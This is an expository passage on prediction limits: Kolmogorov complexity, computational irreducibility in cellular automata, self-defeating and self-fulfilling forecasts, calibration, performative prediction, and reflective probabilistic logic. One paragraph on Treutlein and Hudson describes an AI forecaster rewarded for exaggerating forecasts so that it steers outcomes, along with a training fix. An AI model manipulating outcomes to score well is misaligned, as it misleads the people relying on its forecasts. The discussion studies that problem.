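The proof adapts the argument that no program can find the shortest description of every string. A program can search the proofs in *T* for one showing that some string has a complexity greater than *L*, and then print that string. If *L* is large enough, this program is shorter than *L*, so any string it printed would have a complexity below *L*. *T* could also prove this, because the program's run would be finite, and so *T* would prove a contradiction. If *T* is consistent, the search never ends.

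*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that for Python programs and standard set theory, *L* is well under 10,000 characters. Its example is a three-dimensional film that shows every atom in the observable universe over the first billion years. Surely no Python program of under 10,000 characters could generate the film without outside data, but set theory cannot prove this. A reasoner with such a film of its own world could not use set theory to prove that the world lacks a very short description.

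The same limit applies to a program's own code. Even if a million-character program has its complete text as data, it can't prove in set theory that no program shorter than 10,000 characters prints that text.

A small change extends the argument to a program's behavior. Suppose a search program of under 10,000 characters looks for a proof that some program has no equivalent that short, then runs the program it finds. The search program would itself be such an equivalent, so if set theory is consistent, no such proof exists. A programmer could show that the million-character program has a shorter equivalent by writing one in 9,000 characters, but if nobody gets below 10,000, set theory cannot prove that doing so is impossible.

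## Computational irreducibility and the time a prediction takes

The program with the step counter could prove what its last 300 steps would do without running them. For most questions about what a program will do, nobody has such a proof, and the obvious method is to run the program, but that takes as long as waiting for the answer. Unlike the contrary lamp, a row of cells under rule 30 does the same thing whatever anyone predicts, so anyone who calculates for long enough will get its future right, but perhaps not before it happens.

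A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it step by step.

### A shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90 is a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes black (1) if exactly one of its two neighbors is black, and white (0) otherwise. The new value is the exclusive-or of the neighbors' values, written ⊕, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Let *c*(*x*, *t*) be the cell at position *x* after *t* steps. Then

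*c*(*x*, 2) = *c*(*x*−1, 1) ⊕ *c*(*x*+1, 1) = *c*(*x*−2, 0) ⊕ *c*(*x*, 0) ⊕ *c*(*x*, 0) ⊕ *c*(*x*+2, 0)

The starting cell *c*(*x*, 0) occurs twice and cancels out. Two steps of rule 90 are therefore the same as one step with neighbors twice as far away. Two of these double steps make four steps with neighbors four cells away, and so on:

*c*(*x*, 2ᵏ) = *c*(*x*−2ᵏ, 0) ⊕ *c*(*x*+2ᵏ, 0)

If the number of steps is not a power of two, a predictor can split it into a sum of powers of two. A million is the sum of seven such powers, and each one doubles the number of cells to look up, so the color of a cell after a million steps depends on 2⁷ = 128 starting cells. Running the rule step by step would take on the order of a trillion cell updates.

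In rule 30, the new value is the exclusive-or of the cell, its two neighbors and a fourth term, which is 1 only if the cell and its right neighbor are both 1. The fourth term prevents the cancellation. Two steps of rule 30 can still be combined into a single rule, but that rule depends on five cells and needs a table of 32 entries. The table for three steps has 128 entries, and each further step makes it four times longer.

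Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, build one of these tables for *k* steps and then calculate only every *k*th row. With the best choice of *k*, finding row *n* of any one-dimensional automaton takes time proportional to *n*²/log *n* instead of *n*². The practical gain is small. A table for 27 steps of rule 30 would fill 4.5 petabytes, and a program that used it would need about 60 years to overtake an ordinary well-optimized one. On Wolfram Science, the website of *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that a rule for several steps at once may save no real effort, because it is more complicated.

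Nobody has found a much larger saving for rule 30 or proved that there isn't one. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about its center column. One is whether finding the *n*th cell takes effort at least proportional to *n*. Even if it does, a method might find the millionth cell in a million steps instead of a trillion. Wolfram compares the column to the digits of π. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to calculate the *n*th digit without all the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible, but the effort still grows at least in proportion to *n*.

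Work from 2026 has narrowed the search a little. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives an exact formula for rule 22, in which a cell becomes black if exactly one of the three cells in its neighborhood is black. This rule also contains a term that prevents the simple cancellation, yet there is a quick way to calculate how many cells are black at any step when the pattern starts from a single black cell (128 after a million steps), so such a term doesn't by itself rule out a shortcut. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that one very simple kind of shortcut for rule 30, a machine that reads the binary digits of *n* from last to first and then gives the color of the *n*th center cell, would need at least 8,191 internal states. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026)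 describes formulas that quickly give any cell on a fixed diagonal of the pattern. But each cell of the center column lies on a different diagonal, and the formula for each diagonal has to be found separately.

### Wolfram's claim

The term "computational irreducibility" comes from Wolfram. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985), he treats physical processes as computations and argues that a predictor can take a shortcut if its computations are more sophisticated than the system's. But the predictor is also a computer, and a computer can't in general work out its own result faster than by running, so there is no general shortcut for predicting a system that can act as a computer.

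The paper also suggests that such systems are common in physics, and that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule." It describes four of the seven cellular automata it illustrates as "probably" irreducible, and says only that most chaotic systems are expected to be. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram bases a broader claim on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds roughly that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equal sophistication. If this is true, almost all such processes will tend to be irreducible. The principle is a conjecture, supported mainly by examples in which nobody has found a shortcut.

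Being able to act as a computer also doesn't guarantee that a system has no shortcut. A universal machine that waits 2ᵏ ticks after its *k*th step can run any program, but it takes only about 20 steps in its first million ticks, so a predictor that skips the waiting will be far ahead of it. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) constructs less obvious examples, cellular automata that can carry out any computation but only inefficiently, if a standard conjecture about computing with little memory is true.

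### What the theorems establish

There are processes that provably have no large shortcut. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give an example in which *n* is the length of the input. Some functions take a program about *n*² log² *n* steps, and no program can calculate them in *n*² steps. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

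The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. Every program is assigned a number. On input *k*, program D runs program *k* on input *k* for *n*² steps. D answers no if program *k* has answered yes by then, and yes otherwise. No program that always answers within *n*² steps can calculate the same function as D, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own number. D takes somewhat longer than *n*² steps because it has to look up instructions and count steps.

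D contradicts the output of the programs it runs, but forecasts made outside D don't affect its answers, so even a forecaster who keeps every forecast secret can't always get those answers in *n*² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye also conclude that no method can speed up a universal machine by much more than a factor of log² *n*. But D is an artificial example, and the theorem does not establish whether rule 30 resembles D or rule 90.

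More is known about rule 110, which can run any program. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* describes NC, a class within P, as the problems that a reasonable number of parallel processors can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. As *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains, a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would provide one for all of P, so P would equal NC. Most computer scientists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

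Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting *t* steps of rule 110 is P-complete. The hard part was showing that the automaton can run programs reasonably fast. In the earlier proof that rule 110 is universal, the number of steps grew exponentially with the program's running time, so the automaton might have been like the machine that spends almost all its time waiting. Neary (2008) explains that translating Turing machines more efficiently into the simple string-rewriting systems used in that proof made the slowdown polynomial.

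If P differs from NC, parallel processors can't predict rule 110 dramatically faster for every starting row. The time hierarchy theorem adds a limit that doesn't depend on this conjecture. For rule 90, the work needed to find a cell's value at step *t* from a short starting row grows only with the number of digits in *t*. A method that did the same for rule 110 would quickly give the results of exponentially long program runs, which the theorem rules out.

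Smaller savings remain possible, such as reducing *t*² steps to *t*^1.5. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata that need *n*ᵏ steps to carry out *n* steps of a Turing machine, for any chosen *k*. Predicting these automata is still P-complete, but someone who recognized the Turing machine could run it directly and finish much sooner. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine learning paper, therefore goes too far when it infers from rule 110's universality that computing a cell requires simulating every step in sequence, which Natal and Al-saadi's tables already avoid by skipping rows.

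### Attempts at a definition

Wolfram's original idea, that the only way to reach step *n* is to go through all the earlier steps, is too strict if taken literally. A program could calculate a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one. It would never produce the earlier rows themselves, but it wouldn't be a shortcut either.

Zwirn and Delahaye consider several replacements. One requires the *n*th state to have at least about as much Kolmogorov complexity as the number *n*. But an automaton that adds one black cell at each end of a black row meets this condition even though its future is obvious. Another uses logical depth, the time that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. This fails for processes whose states are just 0 or 1, because a short program can print either one immediately, however hard it is to find out which is right.

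Their own definition compares programs with one that lists all the states in order as fast as possible. A program approximates this listing if it meets two conditions. It must produce some data for each earlier state while computing state *n*, and a fixed second program must be able to recover each of those states from its data in much less time than the fastest listing takes per state on average. A process is irreducible if every program that can compute its *n*th state, for all *n*, approximates the listing.

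It follows that no program can find the *n*th state of an irreducible process faster than the fastest listing of its states by more than a constant factor. A programmer can take any program that finds the *n*th state and add instructions that recover each earlier state when its data appear. The modified program lists the states and takes hardly any longer than the original. Since it can't be faster than the fastest listing, the original can't be much faster than that listing.

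The definition has to cover all *n*, because irreducibility makes no sense for a single answer. For example, anyone can now look up the millionth cell of rule 30's center column, because Wolfram has published the first billion. The definition also assumes that there is a fastest way to list the answers. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, even approximately, so the definition can't determine whether a process of that kind is irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) overstates Blum's theorem by claiming that every algorithm has a significantly faster alternative, which would make the assumption false everywhere. The time hierarchy theorem provides problems that can't be sped up much.

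Whether rule 30 is irreducible also depends on the choice of machine. Natal and Al-saadi assume a computer that can jump to any table entry in one step. If it writes one cell at a time, listing all rows of rule 30 takes about *n*² steps, while their method finds the last row in *n*²/log *n* steps. By that standard, rule 30 would not be irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition uses Turing machines, which have to move along a tape to reach an entry, so the question remains open under their definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list rules 30 and 110, the factorials and the prime numbers as candidates, but leave proving that any explicit example is irreducible as an open problem.

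### Predicting one's own output

A program that wants to know its own answer early needs a predictor that is faster than the program itself. No general predictor can be faster than every program, for the trivial reason that some programs print their answer in the first step. A diagonal argument shows that the same is essentially true of long runs. Suppose that `predict` takes the text of any program that prints "yes" or "no" and always returns the right answer. Choose a number of steps *T*, and consider this program:

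```
me = "..."    # the program's own text, built as in a quine
answer = run_for(T, predict, me)    # stops predict after T steps
if answer == "yes": print("no")
else: print("yes")
```

If `predict` answered within *T* steps, the program would print the opposite, and the answer would be wrong. Since `predict` is always right, it must need more than *T* steps here. The program itself needs *T* steps plus a few more to assemble its text, set a timer and print. If these come to 1,000 steps and *T* is a billion, `predict` can save less than a millionth of the running time. (Without a built-in timer, the program has to count steps itself, which takes longer and weakens the result somewhat.)

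Lloyd uses a similar argument in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) to explain why people feel free. He considers "deciders", which take in a problem and answer yes or no within a time limit, with silence counting as no. He argues that any general technique for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves, and that the same is true when a decider tries to predict her own decisions.

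Lloyd's proof is a sketch that leaves out the time needed to reverse an answer and keep count, so the predictor might still finish slightly early. More importantly, it shows only that prediction must *sometimes* take this long. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that, "on average", predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort as making them. This doesn't follow from the proof, and his own example is evidence against it. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

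The test in Lloyd's title has four questions: do you make decisions, could a computer in principle simulate your reasoning, can you simulate yourself and others at least partially, and can you predict your own decisions? He expects anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last to believe in their own free will, and says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But a person could truthfully answer yes to all four if the last question is about what they will order for lunch, because the theorem rules out only a method that predicts every decision.

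*Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses Lloyd's argument as part of an attempt to define "computational sourcehood", roughly the idea that anyone who predicts an agent correctly must in effect repeat the agent's computation. Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science that he suspects human thought is often irreducible, and that this is why it seems free of obvious laws. Neither idea follows from the hierarchy theorem, because the theorem concerns methods that must work for all programs, and a friend has to predict only one person.

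Azadi (2025) claims in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* to prove that every truly autonomous system is unpredictable from outside, but the proofs fail. Azadi defines a process as irreducible if its running time is no greater than the Kolmogorov complexity of its output given its input, apart from a constant. But given the input, the program itself describes the output, so this complexity never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the program runs. No process that runs for long can therefore be irreducible under this definition. Azadi confuses the length of a description with the time needed to compute the output from it, and rule 30, which has a short description, shows that these are very different.

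Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states, uses them to choose actions, and both senses and affects its environment. The paper shows that *some* agent of this kind could act as a universal computer, and concludes that all of them have undecidable behavior. But a heating controller that remembers whether it was on an hour ago also fits the definition, and in a finite environment a larger computer can work out everything it will ever do. Azadi then argues that undecidable behavior implies irreducibility. The machine with ever longer waits is a counterexample, because no general method can determine whether its programs will halt, yet a predictor can easily compute its future states before it reaches them.

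### Running ahead from inside

A computer can predict many parts of its world before they happen. Irreducibility limits how few steps a prediction takes, but a fast computer can finish those steps sooner than a slow system does. If someone built rule 30 out of mechanical switches that changed once a second, a laptop could calculate days of their future states in moments, without any shortcut. Clairaut had no fast machine, but he could skip most of the comet's orbit because its motion was regular.

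This advantage disappears when the surroundings contain equally fast computers. If a neighboring computer runs the program with the timer, a general predictor that starts at the same moment can finish at most 1,000 steps ahead of it. Predicting everything at once is even harder. In a world of 1,000 equally fast processors, a single processor that simulated all of them step by step would need at least 1,000 ticks for each tick of the world. When the world reached tick one million, the simulation would have reached tick 1,000 at best.

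Suppose a computer nevertheless had a shortcut for its whole world, itself included, and could always answer any question about tick 2*t* by tick *t*. At tick 100, a user could ask what the computer will display at tick 200. If it will then be displaying whether a certain program has halted by tick 400, the user learns this at tick 100. With 20 such doublings, the user would know at tick 100 what happens at about tick 105 million. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out in a world that can run any program at a reasonable speed. The argument doesn't depend on defiance, because none of these questions requires the computer to contradict itself. It also doesn't depend on the delay lemma's point that a full description won't fit in memory, because the displayed answer is only one bit.

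Physics sets a similar limit on step-by-step simulation. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits the number of steps a system can take each second in proportion to its energy. A computer with a thousandth of the universe's energy could therefore take at most a thousandth as many steps as the whole universe could. It could still predict events before they happened if the rest of the universe ran far below its maximum speed, or if most events there were as regular as a comet's orbit.

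## Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a lamp does the opposite of whatever a predictor announces, no announcement can be correct. People react to forecasts too, and this once led economists to doubt that anyone could publish a correct one. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern described a regress in which the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast and makes it wrong again, and so on.

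Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can exist all the same, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls that year. Suppose that a newspaper forecasts the share of voters who will support a new bridge. Without a forecast, half of them would. Some voters like to be on the winning side, so if the newspaper publishes the share *p*, the actual share is

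*R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

If the newspaper publishes 50 percent, 55 percent of voters support the bridge. If it allows for this and publishes 55 percent, the result is 57.5 percent. But a forecast of 60 percent comes true, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The newspaper can find this number by solving *p* = *R*(*p*), without publishing a wrong forecast first.

A correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never settle on it. Suppose that drivers want to avoid crowds, and that if a forecast says a share *p* of them will use the bridge, a share 1 − *p* actually does. A forecast of 50 percent is then correct, but a forecaster who started at 40 percent and kept correcting the last error would alternate between 40 and 60 forever. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about the sequence 50, 55, 57.5 and so on, in which each forecast comes closer to what the public does. Grunberg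 and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake.

Both papers of 1954 rely on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The theorem is easy to prove for a single share. If the forecast is 0, the actual share cannot be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the actual share cannot be higher. So as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the difference *R*(*p*) − *p* goes from zero or more to zero or less. If *R* is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast is correct there. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of quantities, such as the prices of a thousand goods, as long as each stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on all the published figures. Unlike Banach's theorem, which applies to the map of England, it does not require the function to bring points closer together, but there may be more than one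 fixed point.

Rummens and Cuypers expected that a system's reaction would generally leave no correct prediction. For quantities that respond gradually, this is wrong.

### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could make a correct private prediction, and they concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making that prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster also has to know *R*, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no one is able to find. For example, if only half of the voters believe the newspaper and the rest vote as they would have anyway, *R*(*p*) becomes 0.4 + 0.25*p*. The correct forecast is then about 53 percent, and a newspaper that published 60 would see a result of 55.

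If the forecaster is unsure of the reaction, the best forecast may be wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster who wants to minimize squared error when a policymaker reacts to the forecast. The forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows what the reaction will be, but otherwise it generally is not. In the bridge example, suppose the number multiplying *p* is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. If the newspaper publishes 60 percent, the result will be 45 or 75 percent, which averages 60. If it publishes 48 percent, the result will be 42 or 66 percent, which averages 54. The second forecast is six points too low on average, but its average squared error is smaller (0.018 instead of 0.0225) because the uncertain multiplier applies to a smaller number.

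In Palacio-Vera's own model, a forecaster sometimes needs to know less. The model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid traffic jams are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. Everyone revises their expectations after each error. If the group contains enough hermits, these revisions lead it to a stable equilibrium. A forecaster who can predict that equilibrium privately can then also announce it correctly, without knowing how many people believe announcements.

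The reaction may also be too weak to matter much. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reports a review of research on election polls and early broadcasts of results. The review found some evidence of several small effects on voters, but no evidence of a large net effect on who wins. If that is right, *R* is nearly flat for elections, and the correct public forecast is close to the private one.

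### Counting whole voters

A share of voters cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, because voters come in whole numbers. In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon therefore had no right to use continuous variables. He also considered the proof redundant, since some published election forecasts had already come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) also argues that the theorem is out of place because Simon's proof depends mainly on assumptions about society. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the point about whole numbers in a 1998 letter, writing that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Simon published a reply in 1982 and returned to the problem in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

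The objection is correct about the exact theorem, but it makes little difference in a large electorate. Suppose that the forecast is a number of votes, and that raising it by one changes the actual total by at most one. The actual total minus the forecast then changes by at most two at each step. This difference is zero or more when the forecast is no votes, and zero or less when the forecast is every vote. As the forecast rises, the difference cannot skip all three of the values 1, 0 and −1, so some forecast is right to within one vote. Among a million voters, that error is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The contrary lamp is in effect an electorate of one, where an error of one vote is the difference between on and off.

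Continuity is a more serious problem when many people react to the same number. If 10,000 supporters stay home once the forecast reaches 50 percent, the vote total drops by 10,000 at that point, and the best available forecast may be off by thousands. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the world normally meets their conditions, but Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

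### An event that no announced probability fits

Suppose an event happens if and only if its announced probability is below 50 percent. No announcement can then be accurate. Announcing 30 percent, or any other probability below 50 percent, makes the event certain, while announcing 50 percent or more makes it impossible. An accurate announcement would be possible if the mechanism received the announced number with a small random error, equally likely to be upward or downward. Announcing 50 percent would then give the event a 50 percent probability.

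A forecaster who faces such events every day could aim for calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, the event happens on 70 percent of the days when the forecast was 70 percent, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses. This is a weaker standard because it doesn't require any particular day's forecast to be accurate.

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid pointed out that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every sequence of events. The proof is a diagonal argument. An opponent who knows the method can calculate each day's forecast and make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. The event then happens every time the forecast is 40 percent, for example, and never when it is 60 percent. Every forecast is off from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

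### Calibration by drawing lots

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run, to any chosen precision, against any opponent. The opponent may know the method, all past forecasts and the odds of each possible forecast today, but must decide whether today's event happens without seeing which forecast is drawn.

A simpler version, which Foster published in 1999, works roughly as follows. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. For each value, the forecaster keeps a record of the number of events that happened after that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. For example, 20 forecasts of 40 percent imply 8 events, so if 11 happened, the record for 40 percent is +3. If 14 events followed 30 forecasts of 50 percent, the record for 50 percent is −1.

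The record for 0 percent can never be negative, and the record for 100 percent can never be positive. So either some value has a record of zero, and the forecaster can announce it, or there are two neighboring values, like 40 and 50, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the forecaster picks between the two at random, favoring the one whose record is closer to zero. Here it announces 40 percent with probability ¼ and 50 percent with probability ¾.

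To see why this works, let *y* be 1 if today's event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and measure the forecaster's total error by the sum of the squared records. Apart from a term that becomes negligible in the long run, the expected change in this sum is

2 × ¼ × 3 × (*y* − 0.4) − 2 × ¾ × 1 × (*y* − 0.5) = 0.15

The *y* cancels, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. The remaining 0.15 comes from the gap between 40 and 50 percent, and more closely spaced values make it smaller.

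If the opponent saw the draw, it could still do damage by making the event happen after a forecast of 40 and preventing it after a forecast of 50, which would make both records worse. This severely limits the result's use for published forecasts. The result covers an opponent who has studied the forecaster's habits, but not a public that reads today's number and reacts to it, because that public has seen the draw.

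A forecaster does not need secrecy if it accepts a weaker form of calibration, which judges nearby forecasts together. In the example, it would publicly announce the average of the draw, 47.5 percent, before the event, then add a quarter of the day's error to the record for 40 and three quarters to the record for 50. Against the opponent who uses the 50 percent threshold, the forecasts end up close to 50 percent, some slightly below and some slightly above. The event follows about half of them, so the forecaster passes. But the event always happens after a forecast below 50 percent and never after one above it, so anyone who knew the threshold could predict each day perfectly after seeing the forecast.

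Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, apply weak calibration to games. All the players see the same prediction of what everyone will do and choose their best responses to it. The predictions are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a prediction that one player will choose rock gives the other a reason to choose paper, which gives the first player a reason to choose scissors instead. If the prediction is that both will choose each move a third of the time, neither has a reason to do anything else.

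Even fully calibrated forecasts may not be useful. In a town where it rains every second day, someone who always says 50 percent is calibrated, and so is someone who alternates between 0 and 100 percent and is right every time. Only the second forecaster helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. Foster and Vohra's forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, so good calibration is poor evidence that a forecaster understands what they are forecasting.

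### Several forecasts that would all come true

Sometimes there are too many correct forecasts. Suppose that a newspaper forecasts the share of depositors who will withdraw their money from a bank, and that the actual share is

*R*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This function has three fixed points, at 0, ½ and 1, so the newspaper's forecast comes true if it announces that nobody, exactly half or everybody will withdraw. Near one half, however, a small error grows as the newspaper corrects its forecast. A forecast of 60 percent leads about 65 percent of depositors to withdraw, and a corrected forecast of 65 percent would lead even more to do so.

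A forecaster who cares only about being right has no reason to prefer one of the three, but the bank and its customers do. The newspaper partly chooses what happens by choosing what to publish. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even where a correct private one is not. The newspaper can publish a forecast that comes true even if it has no idea whether a run would have started without it.

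Rochberg asks whether a national leader could deliberately carry out a policy by choosing what to predict. In his example, the President announces that share prices will fall sharply. Some investors sell because they believe him, others sell because they expect the first group to sell, and so on. A leader with that much influence would find it hard to give a neutral forecast, since an optimistic one might also come true.

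### Retraining a model on the data it changes

Predictions in machine learning can also change what they predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this performative prediction. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution *D*(θ). A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining because retraining it on those data would not change it.

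They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss function scores the model's errors. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this is Banach's contraction theorem again. For forecasts with a squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition becomes ε < 1. For the voters who like to be on the winning side, ε is 0.5, and the corrected forecasts converge to 60 percent. For the drivers who avoid crowds, ε is 1, and the corrections oscillate forever.

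A stable model need not have the smallest error. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a probability of 0.3 + 0.5*p* after a forecaster announces *p*, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 or 0). For events that nobody can influence, this rule rewards honesty, because announcing the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Here the honest forecast is 60 percent, with an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100 percent raises the event's probability to only 80 percent, so the forecast is exaggerated, but the event becomes more predictable and the expected penalty falls to 0.2.

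Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider the same incentive in an AI system trained to make forecasts. They propose a training method that adjusts the system without accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the example, this method would lower a forecast of 100 percent, because the event then happens only 80 percent of the time, and would continue until the forecast reached 60 percent. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but if there are several fixed points, the system can still end up at a harmful one.

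In a 2025 paper, Perdomo returned to the question that Morgenstern, Simon and others had debated, and argued that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them. His standard of accuracy is statistical, like calibration, so his result does not give an accurate number to announce for the event with the one-half threshold. He also showed that forecasts that meet this standard are often undesirable. For example, a newspaper could cause a run on a sound bank by predicting one, and the forecast could be perfectly accurate even though it ruined the bank.

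## Reasoners with probabilities about their own behavior

A reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements about the world can also assign them to statements about its own probabilities. Some of these statements cause the same problem as the event that happens only if its announced probability is below 50 percent. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 announcement, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if the reasoner assigns it a probability below 30 percent and false otherwise.

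The statement resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all of its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence. The usual remedies are to define truth in a separate, richer language or to leave some sentences neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their main claim, that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, though not for their truth.

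### Nearly exact self-knowledge

Let P(*A*) be the probability that a theory assigns to the sentence *A*. The usual laws hold, so theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(*A*) is the sum of P(*A* and *B*) and P(*A* and not *B*). The theory's language also has a symbol for P, so a sentence such as "P(*A*) < 0.3" has a probability too. The reflection principle says that for every sentence *A* and all fractions *a* and *b*,

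if *a* < P(*A*) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(*A*) < *b*") = 1

For example, if P(*A*) is 0.42, the theory assigns probability 1 to P(*A*) being between 0.4 and 0.5. It does the same for 0.419 and 0.421, and for every other such interval around 0.42.

Let *G* be the sentence "P(*G*) < 0.3". If P(*G*) were 0.4, the theory would assign probability 1 to P(*G*) lying between 0.35 and 0.45. *G* would be false throughout that interval, so P(*G*) would have to be 0. If P(*G*) were 0.2, the same reasoning would require P(*G*) to be 1. Only 0.3 avoids a contradiction. Every open interval containing 0.3 also contains smaller numbers, so the principle never forces the theory to assign probability 0 to *G*. The theory assigns probability 1 to P(*G*) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it assigns a 30 percent probability to P(*G*) being slightly below 0.3 and 70 percent to its being 0.3 or slightly above.

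This works only because the inequalities are strict. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, *a* and *b* could both be 0.3, and the theory would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(*G*) is exactly 0.3. That statement implies that *G* is false, so P(*G*) would have to be 0, not 0.3.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why the principle also can't hold in both directions. Let *H* be the sentence "P(*H*) < 1". If P(*H*) is below 1, the theory assigns probability 1 to that fact, which is *H* itself, so P(*H*) is 1, a contradiction. If P(*H*) is 1, the theory assigns probability 1 to "P(*H*) < 1", and a two-way principle would make that sentence true, which is also a contradiction. The one-way principle allows P(*H*) to be 1. The theory then wrongly assigns probability 1 to P(*H*) being below 1, but for any given positive fraction, it also assigns probability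 1 to the gap being smaller than that fraction.

The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem. It matches each candidate P with the set of probability assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about P. The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, but it gives no way to calculate that P. The theory also can't assign probability 1 to the reflection principle as a general law, because a contradiction would follow. This limit is similar to that of a reasoner that, by Löb's theorem, can't prove its own proofs sound.

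Nearly exact self-knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A comment on Yudkowsky's announcement describes a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $10 unless some sentence with a probability of 10 percent is true. The gamble is worth $9 on average. But if the reasoner is certain it will take the $5, the principle appears to put no limit on what it believes would happen if it gambled. It may believe that the sentence would probably be true in that case, which makes the gamble look worth less than $5, so it takes the $5 as it was certain it would.

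### Oracles that may answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that answers at once, even when no program could work out the answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. These machines are programs that can also toss coins. A query names a machine *M* and a threshold *p*, and asks whether *M* prints 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules:

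- If *M* prints 1 with a probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If *M* prints 0 with a probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers no.

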